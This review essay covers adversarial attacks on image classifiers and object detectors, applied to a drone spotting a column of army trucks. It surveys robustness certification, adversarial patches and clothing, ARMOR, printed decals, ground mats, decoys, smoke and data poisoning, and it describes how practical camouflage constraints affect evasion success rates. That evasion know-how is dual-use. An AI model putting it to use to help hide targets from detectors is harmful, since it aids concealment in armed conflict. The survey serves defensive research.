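If researchers claim that their defence withstands L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, they cannot dismiss a successful attack within that limit as unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues held attackers to the same limit, so a researcher who beats the defence with a larger change has learned something useful about it but has not refuted the claim. They also insisted on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. They considered stopping attacks that ignore the defence a bare minimum.

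Carlini and colleagues saw adversarial testing as a way to estimate a system's worst-case behaviour, even where no enemy exists. Suppose a system fails in one of every billion random conditions. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attack algorithm is designed to search for it.

A precise limit also allows proofs. PGD can show that a model fails, but if it finds no failure, a better search still might. A certified defence rules that out. A model F is locally robust at an image x if

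F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

and a certifier is a program that answers yes only when it has proved this. Verified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that also pass the certifier. Mangal and colleagues proved that, sampling error aside, accuracy can never fall below this share, whatever a norm-bounded attacker does. If the share is 60%, no future attack within the limit can push accuracy below 60%. Their proof assumes that no change within the limit alters the correct answer, which is not always true.

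Proving that a network is robust takes a lot of computing time. Mangal and colleagues cite leading methods that, even on a small network, can take five minutes per image and settle at most 80% of cases. They recommend training the network from the start so that a fast, approximate check usually succeeds.

Certification relies on crude norms because nobody can state formally what it means for two pictures to show the same thing. A second neural network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless. Some researchers apply norm limits to the parameters of a rotation instead of to pixels, so the mathematics developed for small pixel changes can be useful even where limits on pixel changes are not.

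*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when the field moved on to problems without a norm bound. Someone trying to get a chatbot to produce harmful text may type anything. Deciding whether the result is harmful takes judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model, and many of these automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. People still find stronger attacks than automated search does, so a defender cannot reliably generate the worst case. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiments.

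Rando and colleagues concede that even the norm-bounded problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They conclude that a field that cannot solve carefully defined problems has little hope of solving vaguer ones. They recommend that research aimed at scientific understanding focus on formal sub-problems such as the norm-bounded one, but they accept less formal problems when a paper demonstrates a clear and immediate danger. They also note the opposite view that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned to real ones.

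This argument supports using precisely defined problems, but the norm ball is only one of them. A patch attack on a vehicle detector can be defined just as exactly. The attacker controls every pixel in a region of fixed size on the vehicle and succeeds if the detector draws no box around the vehicle. A computer can run and score that test thousands of times.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues about which errors matter. They reasoned that a model that errs over a larger part of the space of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. He replied in a separate passage that the size of that region is usually irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method produces a single altered image for each original, so its results occupy no volume in that space, yet most undefended models get them wrong with very high probability, and an attacker can repeat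 the method at will. Goodfellow would weigh accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under attack by estimating how often attackers will be present, since it is too optimistic to assume they never will be and too pessimistic to assume they always will.

The point about repeatable errors is sound, and it explains why a low error rate on ordinary test images is poor evidence of security. But only an attacker who can change the pixels directly can use the fast gradient sign method. An attacker who can only alter physical objects needs another method, such as a printed pattern.

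### When a failure inside the norm ball matters

Sets make it easier to check whether conclusions about small changes carry over to realistic attackers. For a given image, let B be the norm ball around it and A the set of images a particular attacker can produce. A model fails on a set if it errs on at least one image in the set.

If an attacker can produce every image within the norm bound, a model that fails on any of those images also fails against that attacker. Rando and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they call norm robustness a necessary but not sufficient condition, as do Mangal and colleagues when they call it a minimal requirement. If the attacker can't produce some of those images, a model can fail within the norm bound and still withstand the attacker.

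| How the sets relate | The model fails somewhere in B | The model holds throughout B |
|---|---|---|
| A contains B (an intruder on the data link who can write any image) | The attacker can succeed | Larger changes may still work |
| A lies inside B (an intruder who can make only faint changes) | The attacker may or may not be able to reach the failing image | The attacker cannot succeed |
| A and B only overlap (a vehicle's owner with paint) | The attacker may or may not be able to reach the failing image | Larger changes to the vehicle may still work |

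The 40-by-20-pixel truck in a 640-by-512 thermal image covers 800 pixels, or 0.24% of the picture. Apart from shadows and reflections, the truck's owner can alter only those pixels, and can therefore produce very few of the images in the ball. Those few might still include one that fools the detector, but a PGD attack that succeeds by adjusting all 327,680 pixels does not show that any of them does.

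The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014, in which small changes add up across pixels, allows a rough comparison of noise and paint. Noise of 8/255 over the whole frame has an effect of about 10,300 times the average weight. Paint that changes all 800 truck pixels by the full range from black to white has an effect of 800 times the average weight, about a thirteenth as much. Such a model could fail against the noise and still withstand any paint. In a real detector, the pixels on and around an object count far more towards whether a box is drawn there, so the gap is smaller than this and may disappear.

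The truck's owner also needs one paint scheme that works in most of the images the sensor takes. PGD could find a perturbation that fools the detector in each frame, even if no single pattern fools it in all of them.

Attack algorithms search imperfectly, so an attack with more options can succeed less often in tests. Shirian and colleagues limited the total change to an image, then added a cap on the change to any single value. The cap can only remove options from the attacker. Yet one attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded in 67% of cases with a cap of 4/255 and in 64% without it, evidently because the cap helped the search. Gilmer and colleagues call such a result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the tester's attack was too weak. A model may therefore look robust inside the ball only because the search was poor.

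When an attacker can only alter the scene, then, Carlini and colleagues' "almost certainly" is a prediction about how neural networks behave. The prediction is plausible, since ordinary detectors fail against both noise and patches, but it needs evidence for each kind of attacker.

### Do norm-trained models withstand stickers and clothes?

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) ran the most direct early test on images in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They tested two standard norm-based defences, adversarial training with PGD and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the model label each one, and returns the most common label. They attacked the defended models with patterned glasses frames on faces and stickers on stop signs. They applied these attacks digitally, using a program to paste the frames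 and stickers into photographs.

The face recogniser distinguished between ten people and was 99% accurate on unaltered photographs. The glasses covered 6.5% of the picture. The best adversarially trained model was less than 40% accurate against strong versions of the attack, and its accuracy on unaltered faces fell below 70%. Randomised smoothing stayed below 20% even against fairly weak attacks. On 40 stop signs, the best adversarially trained model scored under 50% against the stronger attacks, and smoothing scored slightly over 60%.

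To check whether the training itself had failed, Wu and colleagues attacked the face models with the kind of small changes used in the training. With a limit of eight grey levels, a 20-step attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 0%, while a model trained at that limit kept 69%. The training had therefore worked against small changes, but the protection did not extend to glasses. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues reported that although nobody had broken the MNIST defence within its own limit, other researchers had already beaten it with small changes measured in a different norm.

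The results are better outside image recognition. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Tong and others on malware classifiers, in which norm-based training protected against realistic evasion. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared training on unrealistic and realistic examples for text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. Unrealistic examples, which take little computation to generate, could harden a model against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. A defender therefore has to test whether the protection carries over in each application.

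For object detectors, the recent evidence is mixed. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, found that training a detector on faint noise over the whole image improves its resistance to patches. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, found little protection against patterns that cover more of the object. They tested a person detector trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. On rendered people, its AP was 0.94 when their clothes had a random texture, used as a size-matched control, and 0.06 when the texture was optimised against the defended detector. The undefended detector scored 0.89 and almost zero. Norm-based training therefore added about six points of AP against an attack that covers most of the target, as paint on a vehicle would.

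### The price of ignoring small changes

A norm-trained model often does worse on ordinary images, as the face recogniser did. *ARMOR* cites an adversarially trained object detector whose mAP on clean images fell by 36%. But the defended detector that Zhang and colleagues tested did better than the undefended one on people in randomly patterned clothes. Mangal and colleagues argue that there is in principle no trade-off between accuracy and robustness if any two images with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart.

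*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when images with different labels lie closer together than the norm bound. A model trained to ignore every change within that bound will ignore changes that turn one object into another. In one example, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a robust model still classifies it as a 3.

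Their program searched for such cases by taking a digit and finding the closest image of a different digit in the dataset, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then moved the original towards that image as far as the norm limit allowed. They also made some examples by hand. An example counted as a success if at least 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit. With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, 37% of the program's examples and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

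Tramèr and colleagues then tried these images on a certified model whose verified robust accuracy was 87% at that limit. The model agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automatically generated images and on 12% of the handmade ones, which is no better than guessing. The certificate was still mathematically correct, because it guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, even on images whose correct label had changed.

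Replacing the norm with a perfect distance measure would be at least as hard as solving the recognition task. If a measure always placed pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things, one could label any new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. With an imperfect measure, a small limit leaves the model open to larger changes that don't alter what the picture shows, and a large limit makes it ignore changes that do.

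The experiments used MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only image task on which anyone had trained models to withstand attacks with large norm limits. A limit of 8/255 is probably too small to cause the problem in photographs of large, clear objects, but it can do so when the target is faint. Suppose a distant truck in an 8-bit thermal image differs from the ground behind it by at most six grey levels. Setting the truck's pixels to match the ground changes no pixel by more than 6/255, so the picture of the empty field lies inside the 8/255 ball around the picture of the truck. A detector that is robust throughout that ball must give the same answer to both pictures, so it will either miss the truck or report one in the empty field.

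The same problem affects targets whose contrast with the background is up to twice the eight-level limit. If the truck stands out by 12 levels, an image halfway between the one with the truck and the one without it differs from each by only six levels, so no detector can be right and fully robust on both. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is unavoidable when images with different labels are this close together. Sensors used to find distant or camouflaged vehicles regularly capture such images.

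### Training on patches instead

Wu and colleagues kept adversarial training but changed the attack. They train the model on images in which an attacker has placed a small rectangle, which can be anywhere and contain any pattern. Running PGD at every position would take too long, so they first slide a grey rectangle over the image to find where it does the most damage, then run PGD inside the rectangle at that spot. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist positions.

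The resulting model stayed above 90% accuracy against the stop sign stickers. It recognised every unaltered stop sign and scored about 95% on the full set of traffic signs, compared with 99% for the original model. It did much better than the norm-based defences against both the stickers and the glasses, although neither was used in its training. The optimisation methods developed for norm-bounded attacks therefore carried over, even though the norm-trained models did not.

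Defences against patches also have a size limit. Zhang and colleagues examined one that caps the strength of a network's internal signals, which tend to be unusually strong at a patch. Against patches of the usual size, the defence kept a person detector's AP above 0.53, compared with 0.37 for the undefended detector. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and tall and optimised it against the defence, the advantage disappeared.

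They then optimised one shirt and one pair of trousers against several defended detectors at once, had the clothes made, and filmed two people turning round in them. The clothes hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96% of frames, and from each of nine defended detectors in more than 64%.

Training on larger patches seems the obvious remedy, but when Li and colleagues doubled the patch size in training, robustness fell sharply. They suspect that a large patch destroys so much of the object that the model has little left to learn from. Their own method combines strong changes in a small area with faint changes everywhere:

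1. Place a square patch at a random position inside each object's box.
2. Divide the patch into a grid of cells and keep the half with the largest gradients, where a change affects the model most.
3. Optimise those cells with practically no limit on the pixel values.
4. Add optimised noise of at most 4/255 to the whole image.
5. Train the detector on the result.

Training with patches alone gave poor protection against full-body textures. When training also included small-norm noise, a person detector reached an AP of 0.60 against one type of adversarial clothing and 0.56 against another, in digital tests where the attacker knew the defence. The first result was 0.30 higher than the best earlier defence. Small-norm noise is useful here as part of training, although the model's designers evaluate it against other attacks.

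Such results depend heavily on how much the attacker knows. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines adversarial training with spectral decomposition, which splits a signal into components of different frequencies. The combined defence scored 100% on videos of people in real adversarial clothes, but those clothes were designed against an undefended detector. In digital tests where the attack took account of the defence, AP went as low as 0.55. The paper calls the test with the old clothes weaker but more realistic, whereas Carlini and colleagues consider such tests of very limited use. Which test is more relevant to a military detector depends on whether the enemy can obtain the model, for instance from a captured drone.

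Certified defences would settle the argument about adaptive attacks, but few exist for object detectors. *ARMOR* reviews two. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on copies of the image with different parts masked, so that some copies exclude the patch, but its protection breaks down against large patches or several at once. A version of randomised smoothing for detectors needs thousands of runs per frame and certifies only norm-bounded changes. Li and colleagues likewise found that certified methods work only for very small perturbations and take a long time to run, so a drone that has to process live video cannot use them.

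### ARMOR and the car on the street

*ARMOR* (August 2026) addresses an attack similar to the military problem, in which a driver puts a printed patch on a car's roof to hide the car from an overhead camera. It also assumes the defender has only a few hundred labelled images from the site. Its main dataset has 780 training images and 63 test images from a fixed camera above a side street.

The method optimises nothing adversarially. Throughout training, a program puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car's box, so the detector learns that a car with something on its roof is still a car. The program also simulates weather such as rain, snow and fog. Training then has three phases:

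1. Ordinary fine-tuning on images from the site.
2. Fine-tuning on images in which everything outside the cars' boxes is black, so that the detector has to rely on the cars themselves.
3. Fine-tuning on a mixture of blacked-out and complete images.

The final phase repairs damage from the blacked-out images. After phase 2, the detector's average confidence on cars with a defence-aware patch had risen from 0.25 to 0.59, but its AP on clean images had dropped from 1.00 to 0.64. It had learned to treat anything that wasn't black as a possible car, so it reported many cars that did not exist. Phase 3 brought AP back to 1.00, and confidence under attack rose slightly, to 0.62. The other defences in the comparison scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against patches designed for them.

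Norm-based defences did badly here too. With randomised smoothing, average confidence fell to 0.46 when the cars carried an unoptimised patch of random pixels. Adversarial training was so unstable with this little data that the developers left out its results.

The experiment also shows how much the choice of score matters. Under the defence-aware patch, the model with ordinary fine-tuning kept a nearly perfect AP of 0.95, but its average confidence was 0.14. AP stayed high because the cars still ranked above almost everything else, but an operator whose display showed only detections with confidence above 0.5 would have seen hardly any of them.

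The developers then printed a patch and stuck it on the roofs of real cars. They tested motion blur separately with three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors, because driving fast on a small site would have been dangerous. The table gives the average confidence.

| Setting | Patch | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cars on the street | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
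| Real cars on the street | Printed | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Toy cars with motion blur | None | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Toy cars with motion blur | Printed | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

In the street tests, ARMOR kept detection confidence for the cars well above the usual threshold of 0.5, and it barely reduced performance when there was no patch. However, the attacker who made the printed patch had the original pre-trained model but did not know about the defence. In digital tests, the strongest of several variations on the defence-aware attack reduced ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48. That is still much better than the other defences, but an attacker who knew about the defence could probably hide a good share of the cars.

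ARMOR also remained effective against defence-aware patches in drone footage of a car park, with a confidence of 0.71, and against existing patches laid on the ground around the car, with a confidence of 0.78. All these attacks used patches, and the study did not test a car covered entirely in an optimised pattern, the kind of attack that defeated the defences against adversarial clothes.

Under motion blur, ARMOR did worst of the three models on cars without a patch. Its confidence was 0.65, while the undefended and fine-tuned models stayed above 0.9. The developers suspect this is because the method emphasises the car itself, and blur changes the features the detector learned from sharp images of cars. With a display threshold of 0.7, the average blurred car would go unreported even without a patch. Adding blurred cars to the training images might solve this, but the developers did not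 report trying it.

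## What can an adversary physically change in front of a military sensor?

Suppose ten army trucks drive along a road while an enemy drone watches. The drone has a colour camera and a thermal camera, each with 640 by 512 pixels. An onboard detector marks vehicles, and a radio link carries the pictures to an operator. The drone looks down at 45 degrees, and each pixel covers about 0.2 metres at the trucks' distance. A truck 8 metres long, 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high therefore takes up about 40 by 20 pixels, like the truck in the earlier examples. The frame is 128 metres wide, so if the trucks keep 50 metres apart, two or three are in view.

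The army that owns the trucks can interfere with this system at nine points. Interference can cause four kinds of error: a missed target, a wrong class, a false target, or overload (more detections than the operator can check).

| What the adversary controls | What can change, and by how much | Point in the imaging chain | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface of vehicles and people | About 800 pixels per truck (0.24% of the frame), as far as paint or print allows | The scene | Missed target, wrong class |
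| Shape | Outline and shadow, by as much as the road and the load allow | The scene | Missed target, wrong class |
| Heat | The truck's brightness, in the thermal picture only | The scene | Missed target, wrong class |
| Ground and nearby objects | In principle the other 99% of the frame, but only in places the army can prepare | The scene | Missed target, false target |
| Decoys | About 800 new truck-like pixels per decoy | The scene | False target, overload |
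| Air and light | Contrast over large areas, but not pixel by pixel | Between scene and lens | Missed target |
| The sensor | Glare, streaks, noise or a lost picture | During capture | Missed target, false target |
| The image stream | Any pixel, by any amount | After capture | All four |
| The training data | Nothing in the picture, but the model responds to it differently | Before the mission | Missed target, wrong class, false target |

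The norm ball belongs in the image-stream row, the only row in which an attacker can adjust every pixel of the drone's picture separately, as PGD does.

### Paint, outline and heat

The crews have the most control over their own trucks. They can repaint a truck from nearly black to nearly white. But like the driver with the roof patch in *ARMOR*, they cannot fit the pattern to the pictures the camera will take. Soldiers on foot are in the same position with their uniforms.

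Changing a truck's shape can alter its outline and shadow, which paint can't do. A crew can stretch canvas over hoops, hang netting on poles or build a false load. The detector may then miss the truck or label it as another vehicle.

The thermal camera responds to the truck's temperature and the emissivity of its surface, so a pattern that works on the colour camera may barely show up in the thermal image. Hiding a warm engine requires other measures, such as insulation or screens. An army that expects to face both cameras has to counter both on the same truck.

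### What limits a painted truck, if not epsilon?

The attack on the column is still an optimisation problem, but the limit applies to the object instead of the picture:

minimise over p in P: the average over views v of S(R(p, v))

Here p is a pattern, R(p, v) is the picture the drone takes of a truck with that pattern from view v, and S is the detector's confidence that the picture shows a truck. P is the set of patterns that the army can make and the truck can carry. Only P and the range of views limit how much the picture can differ from one of an unpainted truck.

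The truck still has to move and fight, so the pattern can't cover its windows, lamps, air intakes or gun mounts. Someone also has to manufacture the pattern, fit it to curved surfaces, and repair it after mud and branches damage it. The same design has to work from every side, in sun and shade, on every road the column takes.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), a team that includes US Army researchers, faced the last of these limits in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They used an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs. One version copied the look of the vehicle's immediate surroundings, but they point out that a moving vehicle would then need continual repainting. The other version used something common to the whole type of scene, such as blue sky for an aircraft. For the column, that might mean the colours of dry fields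 in general rather than those of the particular field the trucks are passing.

Manufacturing limits can be measured, as Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) did in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, a study of printed roof decals seen from almost directly overhead. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which colours their printer could reproduce. The decal could use only those colours, had to fit on one flat panel, and lost any detail too fine for the camera to record. They compared it with a decal made with the same settings but evenly spaced digital colours, and reported every result relative to a control of the same size.

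The printer's colours made the decal more effective against three of six ordinary segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing boxes, and less effective against two of four detectors. Reducing epsilon can only weaken the best possible attack, but a printer offers a different set of colours, which can help or hinder the attacker, depending on the model.

The decals did little against detectors. With either set of colours, they beat the control by at most 2.6 percentage points, so most of the misses came from having any object on the roof at all. In a test with printed decals, Shrestha and colleagues detected no transfer from the simulation. But the test was too small to rule out success rates of up to 13.3%, including the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted.

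### How much effectiveness do practical limits cost?

Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, added practical limits to an attack and measured the loss. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory. They placed computer models of cars on overhead pictures and optimised a single texture for all the cars against three detectors at once, with full knowledge of the detectors. They then tried several limits, alone and together:

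- The pattern consists of blocks about 15 centimetres wide, which someone can paint by hand or apply as stickers.
- The windows and certain other parts of the car stay clear.
- The pattern uses only five colours, taken from the typical colours of the background.

In a separate attack, they changed the car's shape by pushing its surface outwards, equally on both sides.

They scored practicality on production cost, ease of installation and ease of operation. Each criterion received +1, 0 or −1 for the texture and again for the shape, so the total could range from −6 to +6. To calculate the success rate, they took the number of cars the detector found before the change but missed afterwards, subtracted the number it found only afterwards, and divided the result by the number found before. They measured this rate with the simple renderer used to build the attack and with a more realistic one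 used only for testing.

| Camouflage | Practicality | Success, simple renderer | Success, realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture without limits | −3 | 96% | 70% |
| Texture in blocks | −1 | 95% | 64% |
| Texture with windows clear | −1 | 76% | 44% |
| Blocks, five colours, windows clear | +3 | 13% | 45% |
| Random blocks in five colours, whole car | Not scored | 3% | 20% |
| New shape, original paint | −3 | 90% | 79% |
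| New shape, blocks in five colours | −2 | 89% | 78% |

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that more practical textures are less effective. The relation is strong with the simple renderer, where the most practical texture hid 13% of the cars and the unlimited one hid 96%. It is much weaker with the realistic renderer. Keeping the windows clear lowered the share of cars hidden by 26 percentage points, but also restricting the texture to blocks and five colours did not lower it further. The practical texture also did more than twice as well as random blocks, even though the random blocks covered the whole car. If the realistic renderer is the better guide, hand-painted blocks may be nearly as good as an expensive printed wrap that leaves the same parts clear.

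Some of the inverse relation follows from the method, because each limit can only remove options from the attacker, so only the size of the loss is informative. The team also based the practicality scores on its own judgement, and nobody timed a crew applying the stickers or asked a driver to use the car. The team did find that vinyl wraps start at about $2,000 per car.

The shape results are less useful for a moving column than the success rates suggest. With the original paint, the chosen shape could move the surface by up to 40% of the car's width. On a truck 2.5 metres wide, that is up to a metre on each side, which would make the truck too wide for most road lanes. Combining the new shape with a texture halved the limit to 20%, or half a metre on each side, which is still a large structure to build and carry.

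The experiments were all simulated, and the pictures used to build the attack kept the camera within 20 degrees of vertical. The attacked detectors were trained on rendered images and were mediocre on real photographs, with AP between 0.49 and 0.64. A better detector might be harder to fool, and the study's numbers cannot be used to predict results for a real drone.

### Changing the ground and leaving the truck alone

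An adversary can attack a detector without changing the target itself. *CBA* (Lian, Wang et al., 2023) puts the pattern on the ground around a parked aircraft. Targets in aerial pictures are small, so a patch that fits on one may be too small for the camera to resolve, while a larger patch would cover the target. Earlier work had also found that patches are more effective when they are larger and closer to the target. A pattern on the ground can be both large and close without covering the aircraft.

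The method, called the contextual background attack, works as follows:

1. Photograph a model aircraft against black and extract its outline.
2. Fill the area outside the outline with a pattern, leaving the aircraft's own pixels unchanged.
3. Vary the pattern's size, rotation, lighting and noise to imitate real conditions.
4. Paste the result next to the aircraft in aerial photographs and run the detector.
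5. Adjust the pattern to reduce the detector's average confidence in everything it still finds, both on the mats and beside them. Then repeat from step 3.

Step 4 puts the mats beside the real aircraft because the cut-out never fits the aircraft exactly. The optimisation also penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, since a camera would blur them. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) describes the same approach. Lian and colleagues extended it to patterns made using 20 different detectors and tested it physically with scale models. They reported strong effects on those detectors and on others. Scale models are easier to control than a real airfield, where a full-size mat would have to survive wind and dirt.

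The attack suits parked aircraft much better than the column. At 10 metres per second, a truck travels its own length in less than a second, so it soon leaves any mat behind. To protect moving trucks, the army would have to cover the road, and a strip six metres wide takes 6,000 square metres of printed material per kilometre. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues gave patches beside a vehicle a practicality score of 0, compared with +3 for patches on its roof, partly because patches beside the vehicle restrict its movement. When the trucks halt, the crews can use mats, nets and branches, park under trees, or mix with civilian lorries.

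### Decoys and overload

A decoy can produce a false target without exploiting any weakness peculiar to neural networks. If a dummy truck looks exactly like a real one in the image, a detector that reports a truck has classified the image correctly, and a person might well report a truck too. Training the detector to resist adversarial patterns would not change its output.

Suppose the army parks 20 convincing dummies along the road. If the drone's operator cannot tell them from the ten real trucks, a missile aimed at one of the 30 at random has a one-in-three chance of hitting a real truck. Checking all 30 detections at five seconds each also takes two and a half minutes, during which the column drives 1.5 kilometres. But the dummies don't move, so a drone that tracks motion could tell them from the real trucks until the column halts.

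### Smoke, glare and interference

Smoke and dust change the light on its way to the camera. A simple model of their effect on a pixel is:

recorded brightness = t × scene brightness + (1 − t) × smoke brightness

where t is the fraction of light that gets through. If a truck is 40 grey levels brighter than the road and t is 0.2, the difference shrinks to 8 levels. A truck pixel at level 200 behind smoke of brightness 120 drops to 136, which is eight times the change that the usual limit of 8/255 allows. Yet the crew controls only roughly how thick the smoke is and where it drifts. They can change half the frame enormously but cannot choose the value of a single pixel.

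Smoke also affects the two cameras differently, because thermal radiation has longer wavelengths than visible light and passes more easily through fine smoke. A screen that blocks the colour camera's view may therefore leave the truck visible to the thermal one. An operator who sees the smoke can tell that somebody is hiding something, even if the detector finds nothing.

An attack on the sensor disturbs the camera directly, for instance with a laser pointed at the lens or a radio signal that disrupts the camera's electronics. The attacker has to find the drone and keep the beam on it. *SoK* (2025), a review of signal attacks on sensors, warns that corrupting the data may not change what an AI system recognises, because such systems tolerate a fair amount of noise. The review considers it crucial to design the interference around the model's weaknesses, using the same kind of gradient search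 that produces adversarial examples. That is harder when the attacker doesn't know the model, and a signal sent from outside seldom gives precise control over the image. Blinding the camera requires no knowledge of the model, but the operator will notice.

### The image stream and the training data

An intruder on the drone's computer or its radio link can alter the image after capture. They can make the faint changes that the norm-bounded threat model describes, but they can also erase the trucks, insert others or replay yesterday's footage of the empty road. The model therefore covers only some of the attacks in this row, and an intruder would need a reason to limit themselves to those.

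Lian and colleagues consider imperceptible changes useless for physical attacks because cameras can barely record them.

An attacker who tampers with the training data does so long before the column sets out. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes backdoor poisoning, in which the attacker adds a chosen mark to some training images and later shows the model the same mark to trigger an error. The trucks' army would need to alter the drone maker's training images and then paint the mark on its trucks, which requires control of two rows of the table at once. *AutoDetect* (2025) proposes a way to detect poisoning in military object detection. Some researchers keep the changes to poisoned images within a small norm limit so that people checking the dataset won't notice them, but that limit doesn't restrict what the drone may see once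 it is deployed.

### Where general taxonomies put a painted truck

In an early taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues separated causative attacks, which alter the training, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the finished model. Poisoning the training data is causative and everything else in the table is exploratory, so paint, smoke and a hacked radio link all fall into the same category. Barreno and colleagues also distinguished attacks that get something harmful past the system, such as a truck it fails to detect, from attacks that cause so many errors that the system becomes useless, such as those that overload its operator.

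Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have: control of the training data, the model, the test data or the source code, limits on control of the labels, and the ability to query the model. They divide the software side much more finely than the nine-row table does. For example, an army that has captured one of the drones can query its detector and try out paint schemes before using them. They give much less detail on the physical side. Painting a truck, setting out a dummy and editing the video would all count as control of the test data, which they describe as adding perturbations to test samples.

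Vassilev and colleagues give physical attacks one paragraph, under white-box evasion, with printed glasses and stickers on road signs as examples. Their real-world cases are civilian too. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues also put infrared and radar pictures in the same "image" category as photographs, although an attacker needs different materials for each.

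MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), in its July 2026 version, comes closer to battlefield conditions. Its entry for physical environment access covers attackers who influence a model through the place where its data is collected. Another entry, physical countermeasures, lists printed patterns, disguises, decoys, laser pointers and light bulbs. MITRE files it under "Acquire Infrastructure", next to web domains and cloud servers, because the catalogue follows the steps of a cyber operation. That makes sense for tracking an attacker's preparations, but it groups a dummy truck, which adds a false target, with a laser, which disturbs the camera. Hiding a real truck would fit best under *Evade AI Model*, but the examples in that entry are malware scanners and biometric log-ins.

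*ATLAS* does include two techniques that matter for the column. An attacker can overload a system by spamming it with chaff data, so that analysts waste time on wrong detections. An attacker can also rehearse by testing a pattern on an offline copy of the model, then use it later against many devices that run the same model. MITRE also acknowledges that an attacker may not care whether people can see the change. It rates manual modification by trial and error as "realized", its highest level of maturity, and optimisation with full access to the model only as "demonstrated". These ratings agree with what Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishers.

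Defence research bodies have mostly used the same cyber categories. *Adversarial AI in the cyber domain* (2023), from TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the armed forces, sorts attacks by stage of the machine-learning life cycle. Its five types are poisoning, backdoors, evasion through the input, model stealing and membership inference (working out whether particular data was used in training). TNO's *Defending against Adversarial AI attacks* (2024) matches defences to the same five types. Both papers are explicitly about the cyber domain, so they give little help in distinguishing between physical changes such as painting a truck and laying a smoke screen.

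Kunertova (2026) sets out a broader military scheme in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, produced by the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Kunertova divides the targets into data, algorithms and computing power, and considers cyber, physical and electromagnetic attacks on each. The summary's list of attacks includes blinding or spoofing sensors, disabling data relays and poisoning training data, but not camouflage or decoys. Kunertova also treats people as the most vulnerable element of military AI. In the example, that would be the drone's operator, who appears in the table only as the person who becomes overloaded.

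Fang and colleagues classify camouflage attacks by how much of the object's surface they alter: faint changes, local patches or the whole object. This usefully subdivides the first row of the table but doesn't cover the others. The nearest match to a list ordered by physical control is *SoK* (2026), a civilian review of attacks on self-driving cars, which has separate categories for adversarial perturbations, specially designed objects, ordinary objects, sensor attacks and data poisoning. Its separation of designed objects from ordinary ones is useful because placing a branch across a truck's bonnet requires no knowledge of the detector, whereas making an optimised decal does. But it defines perturbations by whether people can see them and the two kinds of object by what the attacker places in the scene, so a faint pattern printed on a truck would fit two categories.

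## Does an attack have to escape the notice of human operators?

So far the drone's operator has mostly been someone the trucks' army can overload with false detections. But the operator can also watch the video and spot a truck that the detector missed. Whether a pattern has to fool the operator too depends on which images the operator looks at and what counts as being fooled. The "stealth" often promised in papers on adversarial camouflage can refer to any of at least four different standards.

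### Four standards of notice

| Standard | The attack fails if a person can | Example that meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from the original | Tell the altered picture from the unaltered one | Every pixel brighter or darker by one grey level |
| Natural-looking | See that the object looks odd for its kind | An army truck painted plain white, like a delivery lorry |
| Inconspicuous against the background | Find the object, or notice anything strange in the scene | A truck in matching colours at the edge of a wood |
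| Noticed but not understood | Work out that a visible pattern is there to hide something | A car covered in cartoon characters |

The cartoon car comes from *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which compares two kinds of conspicuous car. Manufacturers wrap prototypes in dizzying patterns to hide the design, and anyone who sees one knows that something is being hidden. Cars with anime graphics, known as "itasha", also attract attention, but people take the graphics for art.

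A pattern can meet one of these standards and fail another. A white delivery lorry in a green field looks natural but is easy to see. A truck under netting may be hard to find, but anyone who finds it will know at once that it is military and that someone has hidden it.

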